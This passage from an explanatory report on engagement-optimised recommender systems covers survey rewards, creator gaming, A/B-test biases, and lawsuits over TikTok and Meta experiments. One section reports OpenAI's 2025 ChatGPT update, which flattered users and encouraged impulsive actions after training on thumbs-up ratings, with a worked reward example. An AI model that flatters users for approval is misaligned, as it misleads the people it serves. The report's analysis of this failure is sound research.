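Platforms can ask users whether they wanted to make a return visit. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines long-term value by people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences, and treats settings that users choose for themselves as the best evidence of those preferences. Without such settings, platforms can look at which accounts people follow, or survey some users and use their answers to predict what the others want.

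Settings are good evidence only if people use them. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, at most a few per cent of users change settings to adjust their feeds. Defaults also have a large effect. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72% of people chose to hide the number of likes on posts, but when Meta hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. Follows are more common, but on X they matched people's stated values only loosely.

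Surveys reach few people too, so platforms extend them with a model:

1. Show a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" to a small random sample of users.
2. Train a model to predict the answers from information about the post, the user and the user's past engagement.
3. Predict how every user would answer for every post the system might show.
4. Add the prediction to the ranking score, alongside predicted clicks, likes and so on.

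YouTube has described using this method, and five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop were already using surveys about individual items. One platform reported that the correlation between predicted and actual answers was typically about 0.2. A prediction this weak can still be useful when there are many posts to choose from. If predictions and answers follow bell curves, the post with the highest prediction out of 100 can be expected to score about half a standard deviation above average in users' actual answers.

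The survey signal may still be too weak to outweigh clicks. Suppose 80% of people who click on the sound headline from the first section would call it worth their time, compared with 30% for the misleading one. The platform scores each headline by counting its clicks and adding a weight for each click it predicts the reader will find worthwhile.

| Per 1,000 showings | Clicks | Worthwhile clicks, accurate model | Worthwhile clicks, weak model |
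|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 120 | 36 | 60 |
| Sound | 80 | 64 | 48 |

With an accurate model, the sound headline wins if the weight is more than about 1.4. The weak model captures only a fifth of the gap between the headlines, so it predicts 60% for the sound one and 50% for the misleading one. The misleading headline gets more clicks and, with this model, more predicted worthwhile clicks, so it wins at any weight.

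When Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey question to its ranking of political content in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. Some platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but others did not, and there is no clear public evidence on this.

Survey answers depend on how the question is worded. People often answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?". On five-point scales they rarely choose a score below 4, which may be why YouTube has used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

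Platforms have also tried different wordings of survey questions until the answers matched their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with measures of misinformation. Choosing a question this way can make it useful for demoting bad posts, but it also makes the answers weaker independent evidence of what users want.

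### Choosing between the substitutes

| Reward | What it captures | How it can go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return visits | Whether people keep coming back | Notifications and habits raise it without raising value | Weeks or months of waiting |
| Forecast of later use | The same, but sooner | Something raises early use without raising later use | Detailed records of similar past items |
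| Predicted survey answers | What people say about an item | Leading questions, or a model that learns engagement again | Interrupting users and collecting enough answers |
| Settings and time limits | What people choose in advance | People leave the default, or report content to harm rivals | Designing controls that people will use |

Surveys are harder for outsiders to manipulate than clicks or reports, because the platform chooses at random whom to ask. Measuring return visits requires no effort from users and suits decisions such as which podcast to recommend, where unwanted use may be a small problem. Where people struggle to stop, a survey can detect unwanted use that return visits miss.

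*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) suggests another approach, giving more weight to less ambiguous kinds of engagement, such as a purchase or a long comment. The study of X gives a reason for caution, because replies matched users' values less well than likes did, even though they take more effort.

Changing the bandit's reward also doesn't change the company's other goals. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the weights in a ranking formula from the metrics that decide whether a change launches. Teams also have targets over six to twelve months, and companies have overall goals. If a platform adds survey predictions to its ranking but still judges A/B tests by clicks, removing those predictions can score better in a later test.

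Moehring and colleagues want platforms to publish the metrics they use to judge their product teams. They also propose that platforms continuously exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let independent auditors check them. But if the outcome is return visits, even a year-long comparison can't show whether users come back out of habit or because they benefit. The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests independently surveying users about whether they regret the time they spend on the platform or feel they have lost control of it.

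## Creators, other users and retraining

Even with a different reward, the simple models leave out much of what happens on a real platform. Creators react to what gets shown, users affect one another, users arrive and leave, and the recommender keeps retraining on their behaviour. Some of these omissions make the models understate the harm from engagement ranking, while others make them overstate it.

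### Creators who respond to the ranking

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete to be recommended. Each creator makes one item and chooses how much quality and how much "gaming", such as clickbait, to put into it. Both raise engagement, but users like quality and dislike gaming. In a simple version,

engagement = quality + gaming,

user's utility = baseline + quality − gaming / tolerance,

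creator's cost = quality + γ × gaming,

where γ is the cost of gaming relative to quality and lies between 0 and 1. A creator earns 1 if the platform shows the item. Users refuse any item that would give them negative utility, and the platform shows whichever of the remaining items scores highest on its ranking rule.

Suppose there are two creators, gaming is free (γ = 0), and baseline and tolerance both equal 1. Under engagement ranking, each creator adds gaming until the user is barely willing to consume the item, so gaming equals quality plus 1. The creators then compete on quality, because higher quality lets them add more gaming. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, each picks a quality at random between 0 and 1, and the creator with the higher quality wins. The table compares three ranking rules after creators have adapted to each.

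| Ranking rule | Quality consumed | Gaming consumed | Engagement | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Engagement ranking produces as much quality as ranking by quality, but gaming cancels out all the benefit. Users would be better off with random recommendations, even though creators would then make no effort. Immorlica and colleagues prove this whenever all users have the same tolerance and the baseline is positive.

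An A/B test would not detect this problem. Under engagement ranking, the higher-quality item also has more gaming, so engagement ranking and quality ranking pick the same item from the existing content. If the platform tried quality ranking on a group too small to influence what creators make, it would find no difference on any metric. But if it switched everyone to quality ranking, utility would rise from 0 to 1.67 once creators had adapted.

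Making clickbait harder to produce can lower quality, because creators then spend effort on gaming that they would otherwise have spent on quality. Raising γ to 0.5 in this example lowers the average quality consumed from 0.67 to 0.14. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which makes gaming easier. But users are slightly better off with the higher γ (0.08 instead of 0), because some items contain less gaming than users would tolerate. Quality alone is therefore a poor measure of user welfare in this model.

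Engagement ranking can even reduce engagement. If users differ widely in their tolerance for gaming, each creator has to target one type of user and has little reason to invest in competing for such a small audience. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case with ten types in which average quality is at most 0.1 under engagement ranking, compared with 0.67 under quality ranking. With enough types, total engagement is lower too. They also find cases with two types in which engagement ranking is better for users than random recommendations, so the result in the table doesn't hold in general.

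The evidence from real content is weak. The model predicts that quality and gaming are positively correlated. Immorlica and colleagues tested this on tweets from the survey by Milli and colleagues, using likes to represent quality and the author's anger to represent gaming. The rank correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-based timeline and 0.09 in the chronological one. But likes are a form of engagement, so the correlation may only mean that angry tweets attract likes. The test also doesn't measure whether users would be better off under another rule.

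Creators can also change topic, post less or leave. *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems* (Zhan, Christakopoulou and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator in which creators do all three, depending on how often the system recommends them and how users respond. Less established creators are the most likely to give up, so a recommender that always shows the current favourites could end up with less variety to choose from. The proposed system credits each recommendation for the user's response and for how much it helps the creator, compared with not being recommended.

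### When one user's version affects another

Interference between the groups can make an A/B test misjudge the size of an effect. Suppose each user of a messaging app starts 10 conversations a day, and friends reply to half of them. Each user then sends 15 messages a day, 10 openers and 5 replies. Version B prompts people to start 12 conversations. If everyone had it, each user would send 12 openers and 6 replies, which is 18 messages, or 20% more.

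In a test, half of each person's friends have version A and half have version B. On average, everyone receives 11 openers and sends 5.5 replies.

| | Version A | Version B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with half the users on each version | 15.5 | 17.5 | 2 |
| Everyone on the same version | 15 | 18 | 3 |

The test measures only two thirds of the true effect, because version B also makes people in the other group send more replies. When users compete for something scarce, the test overstates the effect instead. If a site always sells its 100 concert tickets and users with version B buy 60 of them, the test shows a 50% advantage, but giving everyone version B would sell no more tickets.

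Interference can also hide harm while leaving much of the gain in engagement visible. People in both groups receive the same number of extra messages, so if those messages are a nuisance, a survey about unwanted messages would show no difference between the groups. The count of messages sent would still be 13% higher for version B.

The usual remedy is to assign each cluster of connected people to a single version. If 90% of messages in the example stayed within a cluster, the measured difference would be 2.9 instead of 2. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes how Meta and LinkedIn have used such designs. In *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026), Min, Yang and colleagues divided Kuaishou users into clusters of similar size with few connections between them. They report that this substantially reduced interference in tests of sharing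 features. However, assigning clusters makes the results less precise, because there are fewer clusters than users.

### Using a product because others use it

Clusters of friends are too small to answer a bigger question, which is whether people would be better off if nobody around them used a product. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, put this question to more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. They asked how much money students would need, or would be willing to pay, in three situations:

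1. The student alone deactivates TikTok or Instagram for four weeks.
2. The student deactivates it after the researchers have offered the other participating students at the same university money to do so.
3. All participating students at the university deactivate it, including the student.

Students had a reason to answer honestly because their answers could determine what they were paid or what happened to their accounts. The table gives averages for each app's users.

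| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The student leaves after others were offered money to leave | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| Everyone leaves together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

By the usual measure, in the first row, both apps are valuable to their users. But 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay to have everyone leave. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap: people would prefer that the product didn't exist, but they use it because being the only one without it is worse. Compared with a campus without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off with the app. Leaving alone would make them another $55 worse off, or $79 in total.

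The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps to check whether students simply disliked technology or enjoyed the idea of getting others off their phones. Students still valued having these apps on campus. In a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that fear of missing out was the most common reason people gave for staying on an app they wanted gone. Among these users, 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram gave it as their main reason.

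The size of the trap is uncertain. In the brief, more Instagram users (57%) than TikTok users (33%) say they would prefer a world without the app, but the payments make TikTok look worse. Only about half of the students who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study (57% for TikTok and 46% for Instagram), and they may have been unusually keen to quit. The deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two thirds of the students at a university, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of this at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more, which suggests that doubts about the plan made the estimates too small.

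A trap of this kind would not show up in an ordinary A/B test or in return visits, because people in it use the app willingly, given that everyone else does. The Facebook study of ads had the same limitation, since it asked individuals how much they would need to be paid to give up the service while their friends stayed. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which people valued other social apps much more if a ban removed everybody from TikTok than if only they left.

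A platform can also increase engagement by making it worse to be absent. For example, a notification that friends are discussing a post could increase visits by making people feel left out. An A/B test would count those visits as a gain.

### Users who arrive and leave

In *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, Ma argues that a test soon after a change measures a transition, because the platform still has the users whom the old version attracted and kept. In Ma's model, the same number of new users arrives in every period, and each existing user leaves with probability

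(1 − recommendation quality) × (1 − loyalty).

Recommendation quality here is a measured statistic, such as a click rate. The recommender can distinguish two segments of users. Newcomers to each segment are split equally between more loyal users (0.75) and less loyal users (0.25). Under the old version, quality is 0.75 for the high segment and 0.25 for the low segment. Both segments gain newcomers at the same rate, but the high segment makes up three quarters of the audience because its members stay longer.

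In Ma's example, a new version raises quality for the low segment to about 0.44 and lowers it for the high segment to about 0.70. User numbers in the table are in units of one period's arrivals.

| | Old version | New version in the test | New version in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Users who leave per period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Number of users | 7.11 | 7.11 | 6.86 |

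The new version does better in the test on both quality and departures, but the platform eventually has 3.5% fewer users and lower average quality. The low segment benefits quickly because its members were leaving quickly. The damage to the high segment takes longer to appear. Its most loyal members used to stay for an average of 16 periods and now stay for 13.5, but a one-period test can record only the first few extra departures. If the platform launches the new version for everyone, user numbers rise for two periods and stay above the old level until the seventh.

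Ma focuses on bad changes that pass the test, but good changes can also fail it under the same formulas. Suppose a version has a quality of 0.80 for the high segment and 0.05 for the low one. In the test, average quality falls to 0.61 and departures rise to 14.5%, so the platform would reject the version. If the platform had adopted it, it would have had 13% more users in the long run.

These reversals require rather unusual changes. For a bad change to pass on both measures, the low segment's quality must rise by more than nine times the percentage by which the high segment's falls. Ma tests the idea only in theory, and notes that it doesn't apply to services whose users can't easily leave. A version's success in the model is the number of users it keeps, so the model shows how a platform can misjudge its own interests even if return visits are a perfect guide to welfare. As with changing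 satisfaction, the remedy is a longer test, but here it must last long enough for the audience to change.

### The sleep-reminder experiment

Retraining can turn a short campaign into a lasting change. Luo and colleagues studied one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022 the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos urging viewers to go to bed, and the campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May.

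The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a fixed bonus to the ranking scores of the reminder videos for each of these users until the user had received one reminder. The bonus could therefore change at most one recommendation for each user, on a platform that serves a typical user about 400 videos a day. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from the campaign group with 100,000 from the control group. A reminder appeared in the feeds of 18.5% of the campaign group and 2.3% of the control group.

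Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% across the campaign group, including the many people who never got a reminder. For people who got one because of the campaign, Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% and total use by 13.5%. After the campaign, total use stayed about 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks before the effect faded. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

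Luo and colleagues explain this as forced exploration. Before the campaign, the recommender rarely showed some users celebrity videos, so it had little chance to learn that these users liked them. The bonus caused it to show them such a video, they responded, and the system updated its estimate of their tastes. The recommender had the same problem as a greedy algorithm that never tries a good arm, and the public-health campaign supplied the missing exploration.

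The researchers compared this account with several others:

- *Novelty or persuasion.* A novel or persuasive video should have an effect that fades quickly, but late-night use stayed higher for eight weeks.
- *Attachment to the platform.* If the celebrities had made people fonder of the app, people might also have watched more live streams, which the campaign's ranking bonus didn't affect. They did not.
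- *Advertising.* The reminders might have worked as adverts for celebrity content. After the campaign, the system recommended more from categories that often appeared alongside celebrity content in people's feeds. But people became more likely to watch what it recommended in almost every category, whether or not it was related to celebrities. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign of better matching.

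They acknowledge that they can't fully exclude a general increase in people's willingness to use the platform. Another test was whether the changes were largest among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, about whom the system had most to learn. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant, so the test adds little.

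Other results also fit the account imperfectly. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 0.6%, from a base of about 2% of the feed, while the share of games rose by 3.9% and anime by 2.5%. If the system had mainly discovered an unmet demand for celebrities, the celebrity category should have grown more. Extra late-night viewing might have shifted the shares by itself, if people watch more games and anime at night. The reported shares cover the whole day, so they can't separate this effect from learning.

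Habit is another possible explanation. A week of staying up later could have made people more likely to keep doing so, just as temporary payments had lasting effects in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. Luo and colleagues argue against this because the mix of content changed, whereas habit would make people repeat their old viewing patterns. But habit and learning could both have contributed.

The evidence that use rose is much stronger than the evidence for why it rose, because the platform assigned users at random and the groups were alike beforehand. If anything, the estimates may be too low, since both groups used the same recommender, which could have applied what it learned from one group to the other.

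The study doesn't measure whether people were better off. The platform's campaign increased the late-night use it was meant to reduce, so it failed by its own standard, but it would have counted as a success in an A/B test on engagement. The study also shows that a change intended to help users can give an engagement-maximising system new data on how to keep them watching.

### Two algorithms that train on the same data

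When an A/B test compares two recommenders that learn from shared data, the worse one can appear better. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. They examined a test on a large recommender system in which some countries got a new algorithm that promoted recently published content, while others kept the old one. Among the countries that kept the old algorithm, those whose users consumed much the same content as users in the treated countries also engaged more with newly published items. This suggests that the old algorithm had learned from the new one's data.

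*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that this can reverse a result. The two headlines in the earlier example have click rates of 12% and 8%. An epsilon-greedy algorithm that shows a random headline 10% of the time gets clicks from 11.8% of readers. If a greedy algorithm on its own gets stuck on the weaker headline in a quarter of cases, its average click rate is 11%.

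If the two algorithms share data in a test, the greedy one learns from the other's exploration which headline gets more clicks, and its click rate gets close to 12%. It wins the test, and the platform launches it for everyone. After that there is no exploration to learn from, and the click rate averages 11%.

The three researchers find that the error depends on why the worse algorithm is worse. Sharing data can make it win the test if it explores too little, but not if it explores too much. Platforms often increase a new version's share of traffic in steps, so the researchers suggest checking whether overall results get worse as the apparent winner gets more traffic. If they do, it may have benefited from the other algorithm's data.

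Training each algorithm only on its own group's data stops the algorithms from sharing data, but Brennan and colleagues point out that both then have less to learn from, and the loss is greater for the smaller group. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping all the data but weighting it so that each algorithm trains on roughly the mix it would have produced by itself.

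### Stages, lists, weights and rules

Unlike a basic bandit, the short-video platform that Luo and colleagues studied chooses videos in several stages. It first narrows billions of videos to several million candidates, then predicts how the user would respond to each one, for instance by watching, liking or sharing. It adds up the predictions for each video, using weights that reflect its business goals, and sends the 10 to 20 videos with the highest totals to the user's phone.

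Selecting headlines in stages limits how much a better reward can help. If the first stage selects headlines by predicted clicks and drops the sound one, adding survey predictions to the final score can't restore it. This resembles the narrow menu in Besbes and colleagues' model.

Ranked lists are hard to A/B test because items compete for places. Li, Wang and Wang describe a test that boosts 1% of new content. Those items move ahead of the other 99%, but most of that advantage disappears if the platform boosts all new content, so the test overstates the benefit of the boost. Researchers have tried to correct for this by working out where the 1% would have ranked if all new content had received the boost.

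Weighted sums make less difference to the argument than they might seem to, because the system still maximises a single number, as a bandit does. Suppose that 1% of readers share the misleading headline and 3% share the sound one. If a share counts as much as *w* clicks, the misleading headline scores 12 + *w* per 100 showings and the sound one scores 8 + 3*w*, so the sound one wins if *w* is greater than 2. If readers shared the misleading headline more often than the sound one, counting shares would help the misleading one instead.

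Moderation rules can prevent the error. A rule that demotes misleading headlines would protect readers no matter how many clicks those headlines get, so a model without rules exaggerates the harm on a platform that enforces them well. But A/B tests also influence which rules a platform keeps. At Facebook, for example, early results made removing some quality rules look like an improvement.

### How the omissions change the conclusions

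These features matter most for predictions about a particular platform. Leaving them out causes errors in different directions. Dean and colleagues found that models of viewers and models of creators have mostly developed separately, so researchers know little about how these errors combine.

| Feature left out | Likely error in a simple model or short test | Richer model |
|---|---|---|
| Creators adapt | Misses the clickbait that engagement ranking encourages | Yes: Immorlica and colleagues in theory, Zhan and colleagues in simulation |
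| Users prompt each other to act | Understates gains in activity and hides harm to people in both groups | Yes, along with tests that assign whole clusters |
| Users compete for scarce goods | Overstates gains | Yes, mainly for marketplaces |
| People use a product because others do | Overstates welfare | Yes: Bursztyn and colleagues |
| Users arrive and leave | Either direction | Yes, but only in theory |
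| Satisfaction changes slowly | Favours content that wears users out | Yes: Choc-Kale and its successors |
| The recommender learns from a campaign | Misses effects that outlast the campaign | Yes, a simple one by Luo and colleagues |
| Tested algorithms share data | Favours algorithms that explore too little | Yes: Li and colleagues |
| Platforms keep the winners of repeated tests | Misses selection for changes in users | Partly: the outer loop of Krueger and colleagues |
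| Ranking has several stages | Overstates what a better reward can achieve | Partly: the YouTube Music simulator, which runs with the production system |
| Items appear in lists | Overstates the benefit of boosting a few items | Yes: RecSim can simulate lists |
| Scores combine several predictions | Either direction, depending on the weights | Yes: the same bandit with a different reward |
| Moderation rules limit what ranks highly | Overstates harm where the rules work | Partly: Chee and colleagues' platform that never recommends harmful material |

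## Court filings and company accounts of product experiments

The models so far take the reward as given and leave out the decision about whether a test should go ahead. Inside a company, people choose the metric, decide whether harm to users should stop a launch, and decide who stays on the old version. Most of the public evidence about these decisions comes from lawsuits against TikTok and Meta, and from OpenAI's account of a ChatGPT update it withdrew. Plaintiffs' claims are allegations until a court rules on them, and courts have ruled on very few of the points below.

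### TikTok's unprotected control group

In late 2021 TikTok developed a way to break up long runs of videos about depression, loneliness or self-harm, and began to introduce it in early 2022. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, alleges that the company withheld this protection from about 10% of US users, roughly 15 million people, to learn whether interrupting such runs affected engagement. James added the allegation to an existing lawsuit in August 2026, and it became public on 7 October. The fullest report is Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges*.

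*TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the test as a "backtest" that ran for up to a year. In a backtest, most users already have the new version and a control group stays on the old one, so the company can keep measuring the difference. *Razkrili dokumente*, a report by the Slovenian outlet 24ur, quotes an internal TikTok review that describes a "delicate balance" between safety and the ability to measure effects on the number of daily users. The review concerned the account of a teenager in the control group who had died by suicide. Biometric Update points out that the documents do not by themselves establish that TikTok caused the death.

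In a court filing quoted by Carville and Mekelburg in *TikTok accused by New York AG of secretly testing safety features*, TikTok confirmed that some of its traffic may continue to receive "the original experience" during a test. It denied that this makes the platform less safe for those users and said that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to see how they work in the real world.

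The two sides seem to use different baselines. James says TikTok made the control group's experience "less safe by design", which compares it with what other users had at the time. TikTok's phrase suggests a comparison with what the same users had before. Regret in a bandit uses the first kind of baseline, because it measures loss relative to the best available arm.

### Why 15 million people?

A company needs a large control group only if it wants to detect small effects. Suppose an app has 150 million users, half of whom open it on any given day. The table shows the smallest fall in daily users that a one-day comparison would usually detect, using the same error rates as the two-headline example.

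| Share in the control group | People in the control group | Smallest detectable fall in daily users |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 million | 57,000 |
| 1% | 1.5 million | 170,000 |
| 0.1% | 150,000 | 540,000 |

Putting 10% of users in the control group instead of 1% leaves another 13.5 million people without the protection, but it lets the company detect losses of 57,000 to 170,000 daily users that it would otherwise probably miss. These figures are illustrative, and averaging over many days would make all three tests more sensitive. Facebook's 2018 test of an unranked feed used 0.05% of its users. After its internal review, TikTok recommended making the control group substantially smaller and shortening the time accounts could stay in it.

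A bandit algorithm would have moved people away from the losing version as evidence came in. If the reward was engagement, that version could have been the one with the protection.

### When a control group is justified

There is a good argument for testing safety features on only some users, because well-meant changes can backfire. The sleep reminders on the Chinese video app did, and researchers discovered this only because the platform had a control group. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to exempt some users from design changes for at least a year, about as long as TikTok's backtest reportedly lasted.

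This argument depends on real doubt about whether the change helps. If TikTok was unsure, it could have used the control group to learn something that mattered to users, such as whether the protection reduced searches for self-harm content. If TikTok already believed that the protection worked, the people in the control group bore a risk so that the company could learn how much the protection reduced engagement. The public accounts of the test mention daily users, "stickiness" and other key indicators, but no measure of distress. That suggests the second case, though a full record of the test might support a different conclusion.

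Users also didn't know they were in the test, and some were minors. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that two US senators asked TikTok in August 2026 why it had put minors in control groups. They also asked for the internal document. According to *Razkrili dokumente*, TikTok declined to hand it over, citing ongoing litigation.

A company can avoid a long-lasting control group by giving everyone the protection in random order over several weeks, much as Google did when it cut mobile advertisements. The people still waiting serve as the control group. The comparison ends once everyone has the protection, so slow effects on behaviour are harder to measure.

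### A reset button that did nothing

New York's other main allegation concerns Algo Refresh, a control that TikTok introduced in March 2023 to let people reset their recommendations. James alleges that TikTok ran three tests in which some of the people who pressed the button got a version that appeared to work but left their recommendations unchanged. This placebo group allegedly had more than 19,000 people before the launch, more than 28,000 in April and more than 16,000 in May. The total of over 63,000 may count some people more than once, because the same person could have been in several tests. TikTok allegedly compared the placebo group with people who got a working reset, measuring time spent on the app and advertising revenue.

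The placebo test has a statistical advantage because it compares only people who press the button. People who want to reset their feeds probably differ from those who don't, so comparing those two groups would be misleading. TikTok could have avoided this problem by offering the button to a random half of users and comparing everyone in the two halves, but that would require a much larger sample. If only 1% of users press the button, the average effect is a hundredth of the effect on those who do. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so this design would have to compare roughly 10,000 times as many people as the placebo test.

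TikTok staff disagreed about the alleged placebo test of a safety feature. The Straits Times' *New York alleges TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment* quotes a product manager for digital well-being, who wrote that the feature was about transparency and control and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that". Another employee defended the method as a common way to test products, according to Biometric Update.

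The placebo is harder to justify than the backtest, because these people had asked for a change and believed they had got it. That belief gave them less reason to mark videos as unwanted or close the app than if they had known the reset had failed. TikTok could instead have told the control group that the reset was not yet available. This would still have identified the people who wanted it, although their disappointment might have affected how they used the app afterwards.

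New York also alleges that even the working version ignored a user's history for only 200 videos. A typical user of the platform that Luo and colleagues studied gets through that many in half a day. TikTok says the allegations mischaracterise how Algo Refresh works.

### The study that Meta stopped

People who quit Facebook may feel better only because they expect to, and researchers can't give them a placebo to help rule this out. Meta cited a version of this problem when it ended a study called Project Mercury.

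The main public source on the study is a brief filed by school districts that are suing Meta and other companies, *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). It quotes an internal plan from late 2019 to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who kept using them as normal. Meta planned to work with the research firm Nielsen and combine surveys with records of people's app and phone use. Staff considered the design much better than that of outside studies.

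In a pilot, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs say Meta then halted the project, arguing that negative media coverage of the company had biased people's answers. They quote Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, asking whether media coverage could really explain the whole effect, and an employee who wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison".

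Meta disputes this account. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025). In a fuller reply, quoted in International Business Times UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm*, Stone said the result came from only a pilot, which found that "people who believed using Facebook was bad for them felt better when they ...".

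Stone's objection is reasonable, because people who think they are giving up something harmful may expect to feel better and report that they do. If expectations explain the result, people who didn't think Facebook was bad for them should have improved less or not at all. Meta could check this if it asked participants about their beliefs beforehand.

But participants in any study of this kind know whether they have stopped using Facebook, and Meta knew that when it designed the study. If a company treats the objection as decisive, no result from such a study can show it that its product makes people feel worse.

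The pilot is limited evidence of harm. It lasted a week, and the plaintiffs describe it without giving the number of participants or the size of the effects. It also compared using Facebook with not using it, so it can't show whether ranking by engagement caused the effects.

### An update that users liked

The evidence about OpenAI's failed update comes from the company's own description of what went wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of the model behind ChatGPT that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on 25 April, and OpenAI began to reverse it three days later.

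OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape their behaviour. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Williams and colleagues had already produced similar behaviour by training chatbots on simulated ratings.

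Changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. In a made-up example, a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan, and the model can reply honestly or flatter them. The total reward for each reply is the main reward plus the user's rating multiplied by the rating's weight.

| | Main reward | User's rating | Total, weight 0.4 | Total, weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
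| Flattering reply | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 1.22 |

If two changes each add 0.4 to the weight on what users like, the honest reply wins when only one change is made, and the flattering reply wins when both are.

OpenAI's A/B tests did not reveal the problem, because the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. One of the metrics was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the model had just been trained to improve. Target's bandit test had the same weakness, since its primary criterion was also the bandit's reward. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" as another metric but does not say whether these included return visits. Even if they did, return visits may not have been much of a safeguard, since people may come back to a chatbot because it flatters them.

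Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process, so it had to weigh these impressions against good quantitative results, and it chose to rely on the results. It later called this decision "the wrong call". It had already said, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

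OpenAI's account is good evidence about how it made the decision, since the company had little reason to invent a mistake. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the flattery, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no test that separated the effects of the different changes.

### What can stop a launch

After the update, OpenAI changed its rules so that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch even when the A/B tests look good. A simplified model that maximises a single reward cannot represent this kind of veto.

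Companies can also set conditions for product changes that work against users. In March 2023 TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily screen-time prompt for minors. Silicon UK's *TikTok Aware Design Harmful To Children, Complaint Says* reports Kentucky's allegation that the company judged the prompt's success partly by whether media coverage improved public trust, and not by whether screen time fell. Kentucky also alleges that an executive approved the feature on condition that it had minimal impact on TikTok's "core metrics", and that the company planned to revisit the design if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%.

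In TikTok's own experiment, average use fell from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, or 1.4%. Under the alleged rule, a tool for reducing screen time would face a review only if it cut use substantially. The limits that adults set for themselves in Allcott and colleagues' experiment cut use by 16%, enough to have triggered the review.

A TikTok spokesman said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context, according to NPR's *TikTok executives know about app's effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege* (2024). He also pointed to safety features the company had introduced voluntarily.

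Even measures of harm depend on definitions that companies choose. The school districts say that Meta surveyed 20,000 US Facebook users in 2018 and classed 3.1% as having severe "problematic use" and 55% as having a mild form. A 2019 survey of 42,000 people in several countries, with revised questions, gave a figure of 12.5%. According to the plaintiffs, Meta published 3.1% as an upper bound for US users and never disclosed the other figures. If a company makes "no increase in problematic use" a condition for launching a feature, whether the feature launches can depend on which definition the company adopts.

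The brief also quotes a senior Meta data scientist who worried in 2020 that "driving sessions" gave the company an incentive to make its product more addictive "without providing much more value". Sessions are a form of return visit, so at least one person inside Meta had seen the weakness of return visits as a metric. We can't tell from a single message how many colleagues agreed or whether it affected any launch.

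### What courts have decided

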